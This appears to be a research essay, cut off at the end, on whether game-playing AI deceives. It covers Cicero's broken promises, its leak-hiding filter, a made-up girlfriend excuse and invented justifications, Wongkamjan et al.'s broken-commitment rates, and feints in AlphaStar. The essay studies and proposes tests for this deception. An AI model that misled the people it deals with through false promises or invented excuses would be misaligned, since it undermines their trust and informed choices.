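To keep Cicero from leaking its plans, Meta had it score eight drafts from the language model before sending a message. For each draft, Cicero predicted how the recipient would act after reading it, then calculated the expected score of its own planned orders against that response. A draft that revealed an attack would score low because the recipient would defend. When the best and worst drafts differed by at least 0.7% of the points, or by a factor of 1.1, Cicero discarded the bottom three and chose at random from the rest. Meta set these thresholds so that the filter would act about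 15% of the time. In a test on 127 situations, experts who had a preference chose the accepted message over a rejected one 62% of the time.

Bakhtin and colleagues compare this discretion to rock-paper-scissors, in which no sensible player announces a move in advance. The filter can keep an attack secret without making Cicero state a false plan. However, it ranks messages by their likely effect on the recipient's behaviour, regardless of their accuracy. A friendly message about another part of the board could rank highly if it left a neighbour unprepared for an attack.

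A second filter was meant to remove messages that contradicted Cicero's plan. The imitation model estimated the probability of Cicero's planned orders before and after the draft message. If the message noticeably lowered that probability, Cicero discarded the message. For instance, a promise to leave Prussia should lower the estimated chance that the army there will hold. Meta tuned this filter on 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero, 20 of which contradicted the plan. At the chosen setting, it caught 65% of the contradictions but also discarded 24% of the other messages.

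That leaves about a third of the contradictions in the test, though 20 cases are too few for a precise rate. The filter may also have been weakest against surprise attacks. It acted when a message lowered the estimated probability of the planned orders by more than 0.005, apparently in absolute terms. If people would almost never attack in a given situation, the estimate could start below 0.005, and no reassuring message could lower it enough to trigger the filter.

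Other filters had more to do with competence than honesty. Sixteen classifiers were trained to detect nonsense using real messages and deliberately damaged copies, such as one with "Paris" changed to "Picardy". Together they rejected 53% of drafts in league games. Cicero also blocked offensive language, repeated messages and about 100 words and phrases that often came with invented facts about time zones, earlier games or internet trouble. Human players chat about their lives, and the language model had learned to imitate them by inventing personal details. The block list seems to have missed its claim to have been on the phone with a girlfriend.

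### What could happen to a promise

In the league's fast games, Cicero could send a message based on an outdated plan, a small exception to Meta's assurance that each message matched its current plan. Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, and to avoid constant interruptions, Meta let it finish writing to one player even if another player wrote in the meantime. For example, a message from Germany could make Cicero's plan outdated while Cicero was still writing to England based on that plan.

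When Cicero planned again, an earlier promise could still affect its choice of orders, because the imitation model took the conversation into account and people often do what they say they will. But for Cicero's own move, the promise had its effect mainly through the small term λ · log τ. Suppose that, in the invented position, a promise lowers the rate at which people betray from 10% to 1%. Betrayal then needs to be worth about 0.014 more than loyalty for Cicero to choose it, instead of 0.007. It is still worth 0.05 more, so Cicero breaks the promise.

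Cicero's design did not require it to tell an ally when its plan changed. A separate model used the board and the conversation to determine whether to write to each player, without access to Cicero's intents. Meta added a rule that prompted a message when Cicero's first plan of the turn involved cooperating with a player, but no rule prompted one when Cicero dropped a plan. If the ally wrote again, Cicero's reply would be based on the new plan, but the leak filter might remove drafts that revealed it. An ally who had stopped writing might get no message before the orders appeared.

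Cicero also took little account of the later consequences of breaking a promise. It considered the effect of its messages only on the current turn, and its value network did not take messages as input. The network gave the same value to two positions with the same board and recent orders, even if Cicero had kept its word in one game and repeatedly broken it in the other. It may have learned some of the usual consequences of an attack, because its training games imitated human moves and human victims often retaliate. If a betrayed ally sent an angry message, the imitation model could also use it to predict hostility on the next turn. Cicero could therefore respond to lost trust once it appeared in the conversation, but had no direct way to account for that loss in advance. Whether Cicero's broken promises amount to deception is disputed, but they follow from its design and did not require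 it to plan a betrayal while making the promise.

### The league result

Over 40 league games and 72 hours of play, Cicero sent 5,277 messages to 82 opponents. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. In the supplement's score table, it came fourth among the 46 participants who played more than one game, which is the basis for its top-10% ranking. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it came second, behind a person who averaged 35% over 11 games. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

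The five-minute turns probably suited a program, because they left little time for the detailed discussions that players have in slower games. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure also helped Cicero's mistakes pass as human ones. No in-game message showed that a player thought Cicero was an AI, although one person voiced suspicion about one of its accounts in a chat after a game. Meta told the participants about Cicero after the study ended.

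In the supplement, the researchers compared the orders Cicero entered with those it would have entered before any negotiation that turn. Talking raised the number of supported moves Cicero successfully coordinated with another player from about 2.1 to 2.6 a game. The human players in the same games coordinated 3.5.

The simulated games give less support to the idea that the content of Cicero's messages mattered. Against six copies of Cicero, a version whose language model received no intents scored 14.5%, almost exactly an equal share. Against six programs that imitated people, removing the intents raised the score slightly, from 32.0% to 35.5%. In those games an agent did better mainly by sending more messages, whatever it wrote. The researchers attributed this to a flaw in the imitators, which had learned that frequent friendly messages go with friendly behaviour, and they warned against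 judging dialogue by such tests. Human opponents may well have punished messages that did not match Cicero's plans, but Meta did not test this by running a version without intents in the league.

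## Whether Cicero deceived its opponents

### What Meta claimed

Meta's team described Cicero's honesty in several ways, some stronger than others. The most cautious description is in the paper, where Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that dishonesty is commonplace in Diplomacy, but that they had reached human-level play while controlling Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They also admitted that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

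Mike Lewis made a stronger claim in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, saying that Cicero never intentionally backstabs, though he added that it sometimes changes its mind. Meta AI's web page for the project presented the "use of honesty" as one of Cicero's strengths. Press coverage dropped the qualifications, with Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* reporting that the designers had made the system "totally honest".

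The team explained what it meant in a Reddit question session on 8 December 2022, *We're the Meta AI research team behind CICERO*. One developer, writing as MetaAI_Official, said that the best players rarely lie because lying destroys trust. The developer added that Cicero does not always do what it has discussed, because it may change its mind, but that it does not lie in order to mislead. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, said that Cicero had only "lied" by accident. He said he could see that it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later.

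Unlike people reading the game records, Goff could compare Cicero's plans with its messages. But his answer is one team member's impression, and Meta did not publish a count of how many of Cicero's broken promises had matched its plan when it made them.

Other answers in the session narrowed the claim. Noam Brown, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero always gave its language model the action it intended to take, but that it might "strategically withhold" its plans from a player it was going to attack. Jonathan Gray said that the check on Cicero's own messages removed "the most egregious" contradictions. Meta was therefore claiming that Cicero's statements about its orders were usually true when it made them.

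Even this narrower claim applies only to the current turn. Cicero's planning module chose the orders for that turn, but a model that imitated people produced the orders for later turns in an intent. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that this saved time and that the future was too uncertain for the best choice of later orders to matter much. When Cicero promised to do something next turn, the promise reflected what a person would probably do after such a conversation, and Cicero had not yet worked out whether it would be a good move.

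Cicero's offers of alliance depended even less on its plans. Diplomacy experts wrote sample greetings for it to imitate in its first message of a game. One greeting offered to keep two border provinces free of troops, and another praised the alliance between Austria and Turkey. Brown and colleagues say that intents still controlled the substance of Cicero's first message. But an intent only lists orders for the next turn or two, so it doesn't specify how long an alliance will last.

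### Four cases from the game records

Park and colleagues give four examples of what they consider deception by Cicero. Meta explained Cicero's broken promises by saying that it planned again after every message, so for each example it matters whether replanning could have produced the same exchange.

Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany to go ahead, remarking that England thought it had Cicero's support. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero cannot have changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal with Germany before it made the promise to England.

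The order of the messages rules out the simplest innocent explanation, in which Cicero made a sincere promise and only later planned an attack. But Cicero could have changed its plan twice. It might have planned the attack while talking to Germany, switched to supporting England when England wrote, and switched back when England's reply made an attack look safer. Each message would then have matched Cicero's plan when it was sent.

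This is more likely if attacking and supporting England had nearly the same expected score, because a small change in Cicero's predictions could then have reversed its choice. If attacking was clearly better, Cicero probably planned to attack throughout, so its promise to England was false from the start.

Cicero's safeguards could have let such a promise through. The filter against leaks would have favoured an ordinary friendly message over one that warned England. The filter against contradictions might have missed the promise, because a promise to help if someone invades is harder to check against a list of orders than a promise to move a unit.

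The remark to Germany shows that Cicero's language model could describe England's mistaken belief, and that the promise of support no longer held by then. It doesn't show when the plan changed. England was misled either way, but the promise was a lie only if Cicero didn't intend to keep it when it wrote to England. Park and colleagues argue from the messages, which don't establish what Cicero intended at that point. Their reading may well be right, but their claim that a change of mind cannot explain this case is too strong.

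In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area as a demilitarised zone, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Cicero's planning again explains this easily, because a new message or board position after the agreement could have made an attack look better. Demilitarised zones are also usually meant to last several turns, so the promise went beyond anything Cicero had planned.

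Meta describes such cases as changes of mind, which is probably accurate but makes the original plan sound more settled than it was. When people say what they intend to do, listeners assume they will stick to it unless something important happens. But Cicero's design allowed it to drop a plan without a good reason.

Cicero, playing Austria, broke a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia. When asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. A change of plan could easily explain the attack itself, and Cicero may not even have had access to the agreement when it chose its orders. Emily Dinan, another developer, said in an answer posted by MetaAI_Official that the models that processed the conversations could take in only a limited amount of text, typically a few turns' worth. An agreement older than that could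 not have influenced Cicero's choice of orders.

Cicero's answer to Russia is less reliable than it sounds. The planning module predicted Russia's moves, so the risk of an attack may have affected the decision. But the language model received only the board, the conversation and the planned orders, not the planning module's reasons for choosing them. Brown and colleagues write that the model had little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complex set of actions, and they trained filters to catch invented justifications. The reply resembles what a human player might say after a betrayal, and it could be true or false.

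After its servers failed for ten minutes during a game, Cicero gave the excuse that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This message had nothing to do with orders, so a change of plan cannot explain it, and Meta's assurance about planned actions did not cover it.

Park and colleagues suggest that the message may have helped Cicero by making the other player trust it as a human. That is possible, but Cicero did not choose the excuse by comparing it with the truth. Meta was partly responsible for the player's false belief, because it did not tell players that they were facing a program. Brown and colleagues say that the team wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and that players who knew would have been biased for or against cooperating with it. In the team's earlier experiments without dialogue, some players had tried to identify the program so they could attack it.

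The first two cases come from a game in which Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues say that its deception helped it win, but better tactics could have produced the same result. They also write that Cicero "systematically betrayed its allies" and that they found numerous other examples. These cases show that Cicero could mislead its opponents, but not how often it did so, because Park and colleagues give neither a rate nor a comparison with the people in the same games.

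### How often Cicero broke its word

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured these rates in 24 games. They recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats, for a total of 69 human seats and 99 Cicero seats. Games usually ended after 14 movement turns, with ten minutes of negotiation for each. Unlike the opponents in Meta's league, these players knew from the start that some of the others were programs.

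Before each negotiation, the human players entered the moves they planned to make. They also marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. The researchers recorded Cicero's intents. The games produced 27,665 messages, of which Cicero sent 20,270.

To compare messages with moves, the researchers trained a program to convert English sentences into structured statements, such as "Germany moves its fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden". They used 8,878 passages from human games that annotators had already converted. If a_msg is an action that player i says it will take, and A_final is the set of orders i then enters, a message counts as a broken commitment when

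a_msg ∉ A_final

Agreeing to somebody else's proposal counts as a commitment too.

Persuasion requires one more piece of information, the set of moves A_intent that the recipient planned before anyone had spoken. If a_msg is now an action that the sender suggests to the recipient, and A_final is the recipient's orders, the sender succeeds when

a_msg ∈ A_final and a_msg ∉ A_intent

This measure credits a sender when the recipient makes a suggested move that was not in the original plan. The recipient may have had other reasons for the change, so the measure can give the sender too much credit.

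| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Per message, Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other. It was also about half as successful at persuading people as they were at persuading each other, although Cicero and people both made suggestions in around 8% of their messages.

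Cicero sent more messages to each human partner than another human did, which lowers its rate of broken commitments per message. Each game had two to four people, so the 69 human seats imply between 262 and 282 pairings in which a copy of Cicero could write to a person, and between 132 and 152 in which one person could write to another. Cicero therefore broke about one commitment for every five human partners, and humans broke about one for every four. By this measure, a copy of Cicero was nearly as likely as a human player to break a commitment to a given person.

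The percentages are also shares of all messages, many of which contain no promise, so 0.76% is not the chance that Cicero would break a promise. About half of the annotated passages from human games said nothing about a move. If one message in ten contained a commitment that the program could check, Cicero would have broken nearly 8% of its commitments to people, but the study gives no such figure.

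### What the detector missed

The researchers tested their detector on 4,792 messages that experts had read. The experts identified 28 lies. The detector flagged 39 messages, including 20 of the 28 lies. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.51. Its recall, the share of the lies that it found, was 0.71.

So nearly half of the messages the program flagged were false alarms. Some came from brief replies such as "Sure", from which it sometimes extracted a move nobody had mentioned. In another case, Italy agreed to do something if Turkey dislodged its unit from Serbia, and the program took this as a promise to move to Serbia. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report the program's accuracy separately for messages from people and from Cicero. The comparison between them would still hold if such mistakes were equally common in both, but people may write in ways that are harder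 for the program to interpret.

The detector also recognised only promises about particular moves. In one game, a person playing Italy welcomed an alliance with Cicero, which was playing Turkey, and then deceived it, but the detector found nothing. In another, France and Germany agreed to demilitarise their border, but Germany planned to move into the Ruhr anyway. The detector checked only as far back as the previous message, so it could not process the long conversation in which they reached the agreement.

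The measure of broken commitments would probably have missed much of what Park and colleagues found. The demilitarised zone was the kind of agreement it tracked poorly, the promise about the North Sea was conditional, and the story about the phone call did not mention a move. The transcripts could therefore contain several striking betrayals even if the measured rate of broken commitments was low. The figures for people have the same gap, because people often lied about relationships, so it does not follow that Cicero betrayed alliances more often than they did.

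Human players labeled Cicero's messages as lies far more often than the detector did. They marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. In 45% of responses to the survey after the games, respondents agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and in 17% they said the same of the AI players.

These suspicions are poor evidence that Cicero lied. Human recipients marked 289 of 1,868 sampled messages as lies, but experts agreed about only five. Players also got better at identifying Cicero as the games went on, so they may have distrusted it partly because it was a machine. Suspicion also makes players harder to deceive, since they will not believe a promise they dismiss as a lie.

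Outside readers can miss many of the lies that players admit to. Players marked 273 of their messages to Cicero (about 5.3%) and 45 of their messages to other people (about 2.0%) as lies. The rate for messages to Cicero is well above the detector's rate. In a sample of 1,611 messages, players said they had lied in 75, but experts reading the same messages identified only three of those 75.

Conversely, some people marked messages as true and then acted against them. A person playing England marked "I am holding London" as true, then ordered the army in London to move to Edinburgh. A person playing France promised to keep Burgundy clear, marked the promise as true, and later moved in. Some of these players may have marked their messages carelessly, but Wongkamjan and colleagues think that people are sometimes honest at first and then decide to break their word. Meta's explanation for Cicero's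 broken promises therefore also applies to some promises broken by people.

The study recorded Cicero's intents but used them to measure persuasion. Cicero broke 53 commitments to people, and the study does not report how many of these already conflicted with Cicero's plan when it made them. That number would be the most direct test of Meta's claim.

### Whether the messages helped it win

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, although it persuaded people only half as often as they persuaded each other. It sometimes finished with far more territory than people did. When playing Austria, copies of Cicero averaged 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people.

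The 180 games among copies of Cicero support the same conclusion, since the kind of message made no statistically significant difference to the results. The random messages were realistic in that they came from the right country in the right year, but they would seldom have matched the position on the board. If they could replace Cicero's own messages with no clear loss, false promises are unlikely to have been important to winning those games.

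Games with people could be different. People adopted 10.9% of Cicero's suggestions, while other copies of Cicero adopted 7.0%. A single false promise can also decide a game if it persuades an opponent to leave a border undefended at the right moment, and averages over many messages would hardly show this. The clearest test would be for Cicero to play people without sending messages, or sending only statements about moves. Dinan said in the question session that Meta had not tried a silent version with people because players would probably find it frustrating and stop cooperating. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed five to ten games with a version limited to statements about moves.

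### Whether deception needs an intention

Someone could accept all of this evidence and still deny that Cicero deceived anyone. In *Would AI Lie to You*, published in Communications of the ACM, James Hendler of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute defines lying as intentionally saying something untrue to make someone believe it. He argues that AI systems have no intentions, so by this definition a generative AI system cannot lie. This argument is consistent, but it applies whatever the system does. Even a program that stored a plan to attack and then promised peace would not be lying, any more than a program that got a date wrong.

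A comment in *On the Diplomacy AI* compares Cicero to a computer opponent in the strategy game Civilization that signs a peace treaty and sometimes attacks anyway, depending on a die roll. The writer thinks it makes little sense to call either deceptive. The comparison works fairly well for a promise that Cicero dropped when it planned again. It works less well for how Cicero selected messages, because its filter against leaks compared drafts by predicting how the recipient would respond to each, while a die roll doesn't depend on what the other player will believe.

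*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) keeps intention in the definition of deception but describes it in a way that can be applied to a program. An agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to believe something false that it does not itself believe. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. It believes a statement if it acts as though the statement is true and would act differently if it learned the statement was false. Neither test requires the agent to be conscious.

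Under this definition, whether Cicero deceived England in the North Sea case depends on what happened inside Cicero. If it was still planning the attack when it promised to support England, its planned orders would show that it did not believe the promise. The test for intention is to imagine that England was certain to leave the North Sea open whatever Cicero wrote. All the drafts would then have had about the same expected score, so the filter would not have rejected one for revealing the attack. If Cicero was planning the attack and the filter did reject such a draft in the real game, Cicero sent the message it did partly because of how England was expected to respond, and there is a good case for calling that deception.

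If the filter played no part, the promise came from a model imitating friendly messages, and England's false belief was a side effect. If Cicero had switched to planning to support England, its promise matched its plan and it did not deceive England at that point. The three possibilities could produce the same transcript.

None of this required a component with the goal of deceiving England, and Meta had built none for telling lies. Brown and colleagues say that one filter chose messages that would strengthen the recipient's expectation that Cicero would carry out its plan, and another chose messages that would influence the recipient to Cicero's benefit. When Cicero planned to help someone, a single message could do both. When it planned to attack, strengthening that expectation would have meant warning the recipient, so the filters conflicted. A reassuring message could get through because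 it helped Cicero's position.

For deception, Park and colleagues require only a regular pattern of false beliefs and an outcome, such as winning, that explains the pattern. Cicero broke about two commitments to human players per game in the 24-game study, which is regular enough. It is harder to show that winning explains the pattern. Cicero chose its orders to improve its score, so winning explains why it attacked people who trusted it. But it explains much less about what Cicero had told them beforehand, since most of its wording came from imitating people and its filter against leaks rarely intervened. By this definition Cicero probably did deceive some of its opponents, but the evidence that it misled them in order to win is weaker than the evidence that it broke its commitments.

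## Feints, early attacks and expansion in AlphaStar

AlphaStar could not talk to its opponents, so it could deceive them only through how it moved its units. Park and colleagues write that it learned to distract opponents by sending forces to an area it did not intend to attack, and that this helped it defeat 99.8% of active players. It could have learned these feints from the human games it copied or from its later games against other agents.

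### Learning from human games

Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind first trained a network to imitate human players. From 971,000 replays of players in the top 22%, it learned to predict each action based on what the player had seen and done so far. They then trained it further on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. The resulting network, AlphaStar Supervised, placed above 84% of human players on the official server, though it had never trained by playing against an opponent.

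A network trained to predict human moves from replays can learn to feint without any information about the purpose of a feint. If human players feint, the replays include those moves, and the network predicts human play more accurately when it copies them.

Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward that depended on the match result. That reward alone gives an agent little help in finding new strategies. For example, an agent that fights well with ground troops will do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it has not learned to use them. It is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of correct steps needed to make aircraft effective.

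Vinyals and colleagues therefore used human play in training in two further ways. They penalised the agent when its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network. They also gave it summaries of strategies from human games, written z, so that the policy became π(aₜ | sₜ, z), where sₜ is everything the agent has observed and done so far. Each summary listed the first 20 units and buildings a player made, and what the player had over the whole game. In some training games, the agent earned extra reward for following the human strategy in the summary, whereas OpenAI Five was rewarded for gold and kills.

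The summaries recorded what players built but not where they sent their troops, so the extra reward could encourage a human-style rush but could not directly encourage a feint. The penalty applied to every action, including troop movements, so it could preserve feints that the network had copied. When AlphaStar played on the official server, it had no summary to follow and chose its own strategy.

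Another part of the training could have made feints easier to learn. During training, a value function used both players' observations to estimate how the match would end, and the training procedure favoured actions that improved AlphaStar's predicted result. If a decoy drew the defenders to the wrong side of their base, the estimate could improve immediately, even if AlphaStar's own units could not see where the defenders had gone. Vinyals and colleagues added the opponent's observations to make the estimates less noisy. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained with this information won 82% of their games, compared with 22% for agents trained without it. In real matches, the policy acted only on its own side's observations.

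### Why a league produces surprise attacks

After imitation learning, DeepMind trained 12 agents in a league for 44 days. It regularly saved frozen copies of them as further opponents, and by the end the league had almost 900 players. Each of the three races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters.

A main agent had to do well against everyone. It played about a third of its games against current main agents and half against past players from the whole league. The remaining 15% were mostly against past main exploiters and older main agents that it could no longer beat. To choose among past players, the league gave opponent B the probability

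P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C]), with f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

where A is the learning agent, C runs over all the candidates and p is a positive number. The agent therefore met an opponent more often the more often it lost to that opponent.

Suppose a main agent has ten past opponents. It beats nine of them 95% of the time, but the tenth rushes and wins 80% of their games. If the league chose opponents evenly, the agent would face the rusher in 10% of these games. With p = 1, it faces the rusher in 64% of them, and with p = 2 in 97%. An agent trained only for a good average win rate could ignore one rare attack, but this rule makes it practise against that attack until it can defend.

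The main exploiters supplied many of the attacks. They trained to beat only the main agents, so a risky rush that fails against a prepared opponent was a good strategy if the main agents were not prepared. Once an exploiter had beaten all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or had reached a time limit, DeepMind saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation network. The main agents could then practise against the saved copy while the exploiter looked for another weakness. League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

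Vinyals and colleagues tested the main agents against agents trained to follow 17 chosen strategies. One was the cannon rush, in which a player builds gun towers close to the enemy base early in the game. As training went on, the main agents beat more of these strategies, and the main exploiters had less success against the main agents. Both results suggest that the main agents learned in the league to defend against surprise attacks.

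In a Nature news article reprinted by Scientific American, Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, called AlphaStar impressive but thought this defence still left it vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. The exploiters' attacks are poor evidence of how AlphaStar played against people, because only main agents played on the official server.

### What human data and exploiters contributed

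Vinyals and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to measure how much each contributes. They used only one map, one race and a shorter training run, and rated each version by its results against a fixed group of test agents. On this scale, the easiest built-in StarCraft II opponent they tested scored 418 and the "elite" one scored 603.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
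| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| As above, with the penalty for departing from imitation | 1,400 |
| As above, with strategy summaries | 1,540 |
| As above, with main exploiters in the league | 1,693 |
| As above, with league exploiters too | 1,824 |

Without human data, the agent did worse than the easiest built-in opponent. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation until the researchers also used human play to guide it. Exploiters added another 284 points, which on this scale means winning about 67% of games against the version without them. They also made the league as a whole harder to exploit, raising its score on a separate measure from 6% to 62%.

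The way the league chose opponents also mattered. Plain self-play produced a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and games against difficult past opponents. But an agent trained by plain self-play became worse at beating some of its predecessors. Against the past opponent it did worst against, it won 46% of games on average, compared with 71% for an agent trained on the mixture.

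These results show that AlphaStar needed human data to become strong and that exploiters made it stronger, but they do not show how either affected its style of play, because the researchers did not count rushes or feints in any version. The short training run may also exaggerate the value of human data, since an agent that starts without it has the most to gain from longer training.

### Rushes, workers and new bases

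DeepMind's January 2019 announcement gives the best description of how AlphaStar's strategies changed. It covers an earlier league that ran for 14 days. At first, the agents favoured what players call "cheesy" strategies, including very fast attacks with cannons or Dark Templars, soldiers that the enemy cannot see without a detector. As training went on, the agents dropped these risky attacks. Some began to build more workers than usual, and others sacrificed two flying units called Oracles to disrupt the enemy's workers.

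This order makes sense, because rushes work best while opponents are bad at defending, and extra workers help only later. AlphaStar received no reward for holding resources, so if the league strengthened this habit, it was probably because agents with more resources won more often. A player can also expand by building new bases, but neither DeepMind's announcement nor the 2019 paper reports how often or how early AlphaStar did so. The published evidence of resource grabbing is therefore mainly about workers.

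None of these examples is clearly a feint, which has to show the opponent something misleading. *Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs*, a paper on movement that hides its destination, distinguishes hiding key information from presenting misleading information. A Dark Templar rush works by hiding the attack. The Oracles' attack on the workers does real damage, so it can help even if the opponent understands what is happening.

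It is harder to tell which of these habits AlphaStar copied from people. People used cannon rushes long before AlphaStar, and every agent began as an imitation of human players, so the rushes probably did not originate in the league. League training did change how often the agents used them. The shift towards more workers looks more like a product of the league, but DeepMind did not compare it with the human replays. Some unusual choices may have come from extra goals that the developers gave certain agents in the early league, such as building more of a particular unit.

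Opponents' impressions are also inconclusive. DeepMind quotes MaNa as saying that AlphaStar had "a very human style of gameplay", but he told GamesBeat that it was "a different kind of StarCraft".

### The source of the feint claim

Park and colleagues cite a January 2019 Vox news report by Kelsey Piper for their claim about feints. Piper was writing about DeepMind's public demonstration, in which AlphaStar "won all but one of the games it played". pbokelly (2019) quoted the report's opening in *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game* on 25 January, the day after the demonstration.

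AlphaStar had played the winning games the month before. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, it beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch five times on 12 December 2018 and MaNa five times a week later. TLO played Protoss, which was not his usual race. The live audience saw recordings of wins, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, but not of all ten, according to NDTV.

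The 99.8% figure describes a later version of AlphaStar than the December system, which Vinyals and colleagues call "different, preliminary". DeepMind also called the December system preliminary in October 2019. Its agents played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map. They could see every visible unit without moving a camera, and they had looser limits on how often they could act. The later version played all three races on four maps, used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds.

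A feint in December 2018 therefore cannot have helped AlphaStar earn its 2019 ranking. DeepMind trained the later version in a similar way, so it may have feinted too, but showing this would require evidence from its own games. Park and colleagues say that AlphaStar's "game data" demonstrate effective feints, but they do not identify a game, give a count or estimate how much the feints helped. Neither DeepMind's January announcement nor the 2019 paper mentions feints.

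Even several feints in the December games might not be a pattern in one policy, because DeepMind used a slightly different version of AlphaStar in each game, according to NDTV. IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind’s AI Shows Itself to Be a World-Beating World Builder* describes how TLO adjusted his play to counter the moves the first agent used most, but then faced agents with different tendencies. Some of the surprise therefore came from DeepMind's decision to change agents between games.

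The December wins may have other explanations. AlphaStar took fewer actions per minute on average than either professional, but its rate of effective actions sometimes briefly exceeded theirs. Precise control at those moments could win a battle without any deception. DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions in overall strategy and unit control, and did not say how much any single tactic contributed.

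The ranking is limited evidence about deception. Vinyals and colleagues note that the games on the official server did not measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play. Opponents who met the same policy many times might learn to ignore its decoys.

Researchers could still look for feints in the version that earned the ranking, because DeepMind published the replays of its online games. These include 90 games by AlphaStar Supervised, 180 from midway through league training and 90 by the final version. Researchers could define a decoy in advance, for example as a small force that approaches a base, draws defenders and leaves shortly before a larger force attacks elsewhere. AlphaStar probably copied decoys from people if they were equally common in all three groups, while the league probably encouraged them if they became more common as training went on. But the later versions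 faced stronger opponents, so a fair comparison would also need the rate at which those opponents used decoys.

### The game AlphaStar lost

In the live match on 24 January 2019, the human player MaNa used threats to pull AlphaStar's army out of position. He repeatedly flew a warp prism, a transport that can drop soldiers, towards AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar's army went back to defend, set out again when the transport withdrew, and turned round when it returned. This gave MaNa time to build a stronger army, and he won. A commenter in *Do you want Skynets?* (2019), a MetaFilter discussion, wrote that AlphaStar's agents could not handle this kind of raid.

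MaNa's transport could have dropped soldiers at any time, so the threat was real. It was a feint only on the trips when he did not intend to drop them. Either way, a good human player would probably have left a few units at home and continued the attack with the rest.

AlphaStar's response is weak evidence against the idea that its league was full of feints. DeepMind had trained this agent against the league, so if its opponents had often made threats and withdrawn, it should have had practice dealing with them. But the agent was a prototype that had trained for only seven days. GamesBeat puts its experience at about 20 years of play, compared with 200 for the earlier agents. Longer training might have fixed the problem, and agents can learn to use a trick before they learn to defend against it.

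### Testing whether a feint depends on belief

A decoy can help for reasons that have nothing to do with false beliefs. It might kill workers, reveal part of the map or force the opponent to divide an army. To separate these effects, researchers could start many games from the same saved position, with and without the decoy, and vary whether the opponent can see it. If W is the win rate, the benefit that depends on the opponent seeing the decoy is

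(W[decoy, seen] − W[no decoy, seen]) − (W[decoy, unseen] − W[no decoy, unseen])

Suppose the decoy raises the win rate from 50% to 58% when the opponent can see it, and from 50% to 51% when the opponent cannot. Seven of the eight points depend on the opponent seeing it. The opponent may still not have believed anything false, because a sensible player may send defenders to meet a small but real threat. A further test would let the opponent see the main army as well. If the seven points disappear, the decoy probably worked by misleading the opponent about where the main attack would come. If they remain, it probably worked by dividing the defence.

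AlphaStar could pass these tests without taking the opponent's beliefs into account. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes between agents that learn to deceive by trial and error and agents that target another player's reasoning. DeepMind did not give AlphaStar a separate component for working out what its opponent believed, so it probably learned any feints by trial and error. However, its network had a memory of the game so far and could have used it to keep track of what the opponent had seen.

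To find out, researchers could change only the evidence AlphaStar has about what the opponent knows. In one set of games, AlphaStar would see an enemy scout watching the decoy's route, and in another it would see the scout leave. Researchers could also have the opponent ignore the first decoy and check whether AlphaStar sends a second. A policy that takes account of what the opponent believes should send fewer decoys when nobody is watching or when the opponent has ignored an earlier one.

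The two kinds of test matter for different definitions of deception. A habit learned by trial and error could count as deception under Park and colleagues' definition. Ward and colleagues' definition requires intention, so it matters whether AlphaStar would still send the decoy if the defenders were already out of position. If it sent decoys just as often in that case, it would not be sending them to mislead anyone.

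## Gold, map control and pressure in OpenAI Five

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five without human games, so unlike AlphaStar, it cannot have copied its aggression from replays. Human judgement shaped its training mainly through extra rewards for gold and other intermediate achievements. These rewards make it hard to tell which habits it learned only because they helped it win.

OpenAI (2018) reported that OpenAI Five started from random settings and played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota 2 against itself every day. By the match against OG, it had played about 45,000 years, according to OpenAI (2019). In the first games, the heroes wandered aimlessly. After several hours they were collecting gold from creeps, and after several days they were trying to take valuable pick-ups from their opponents. Later they learned to attack in groups of five.

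### What OpenAI paid for

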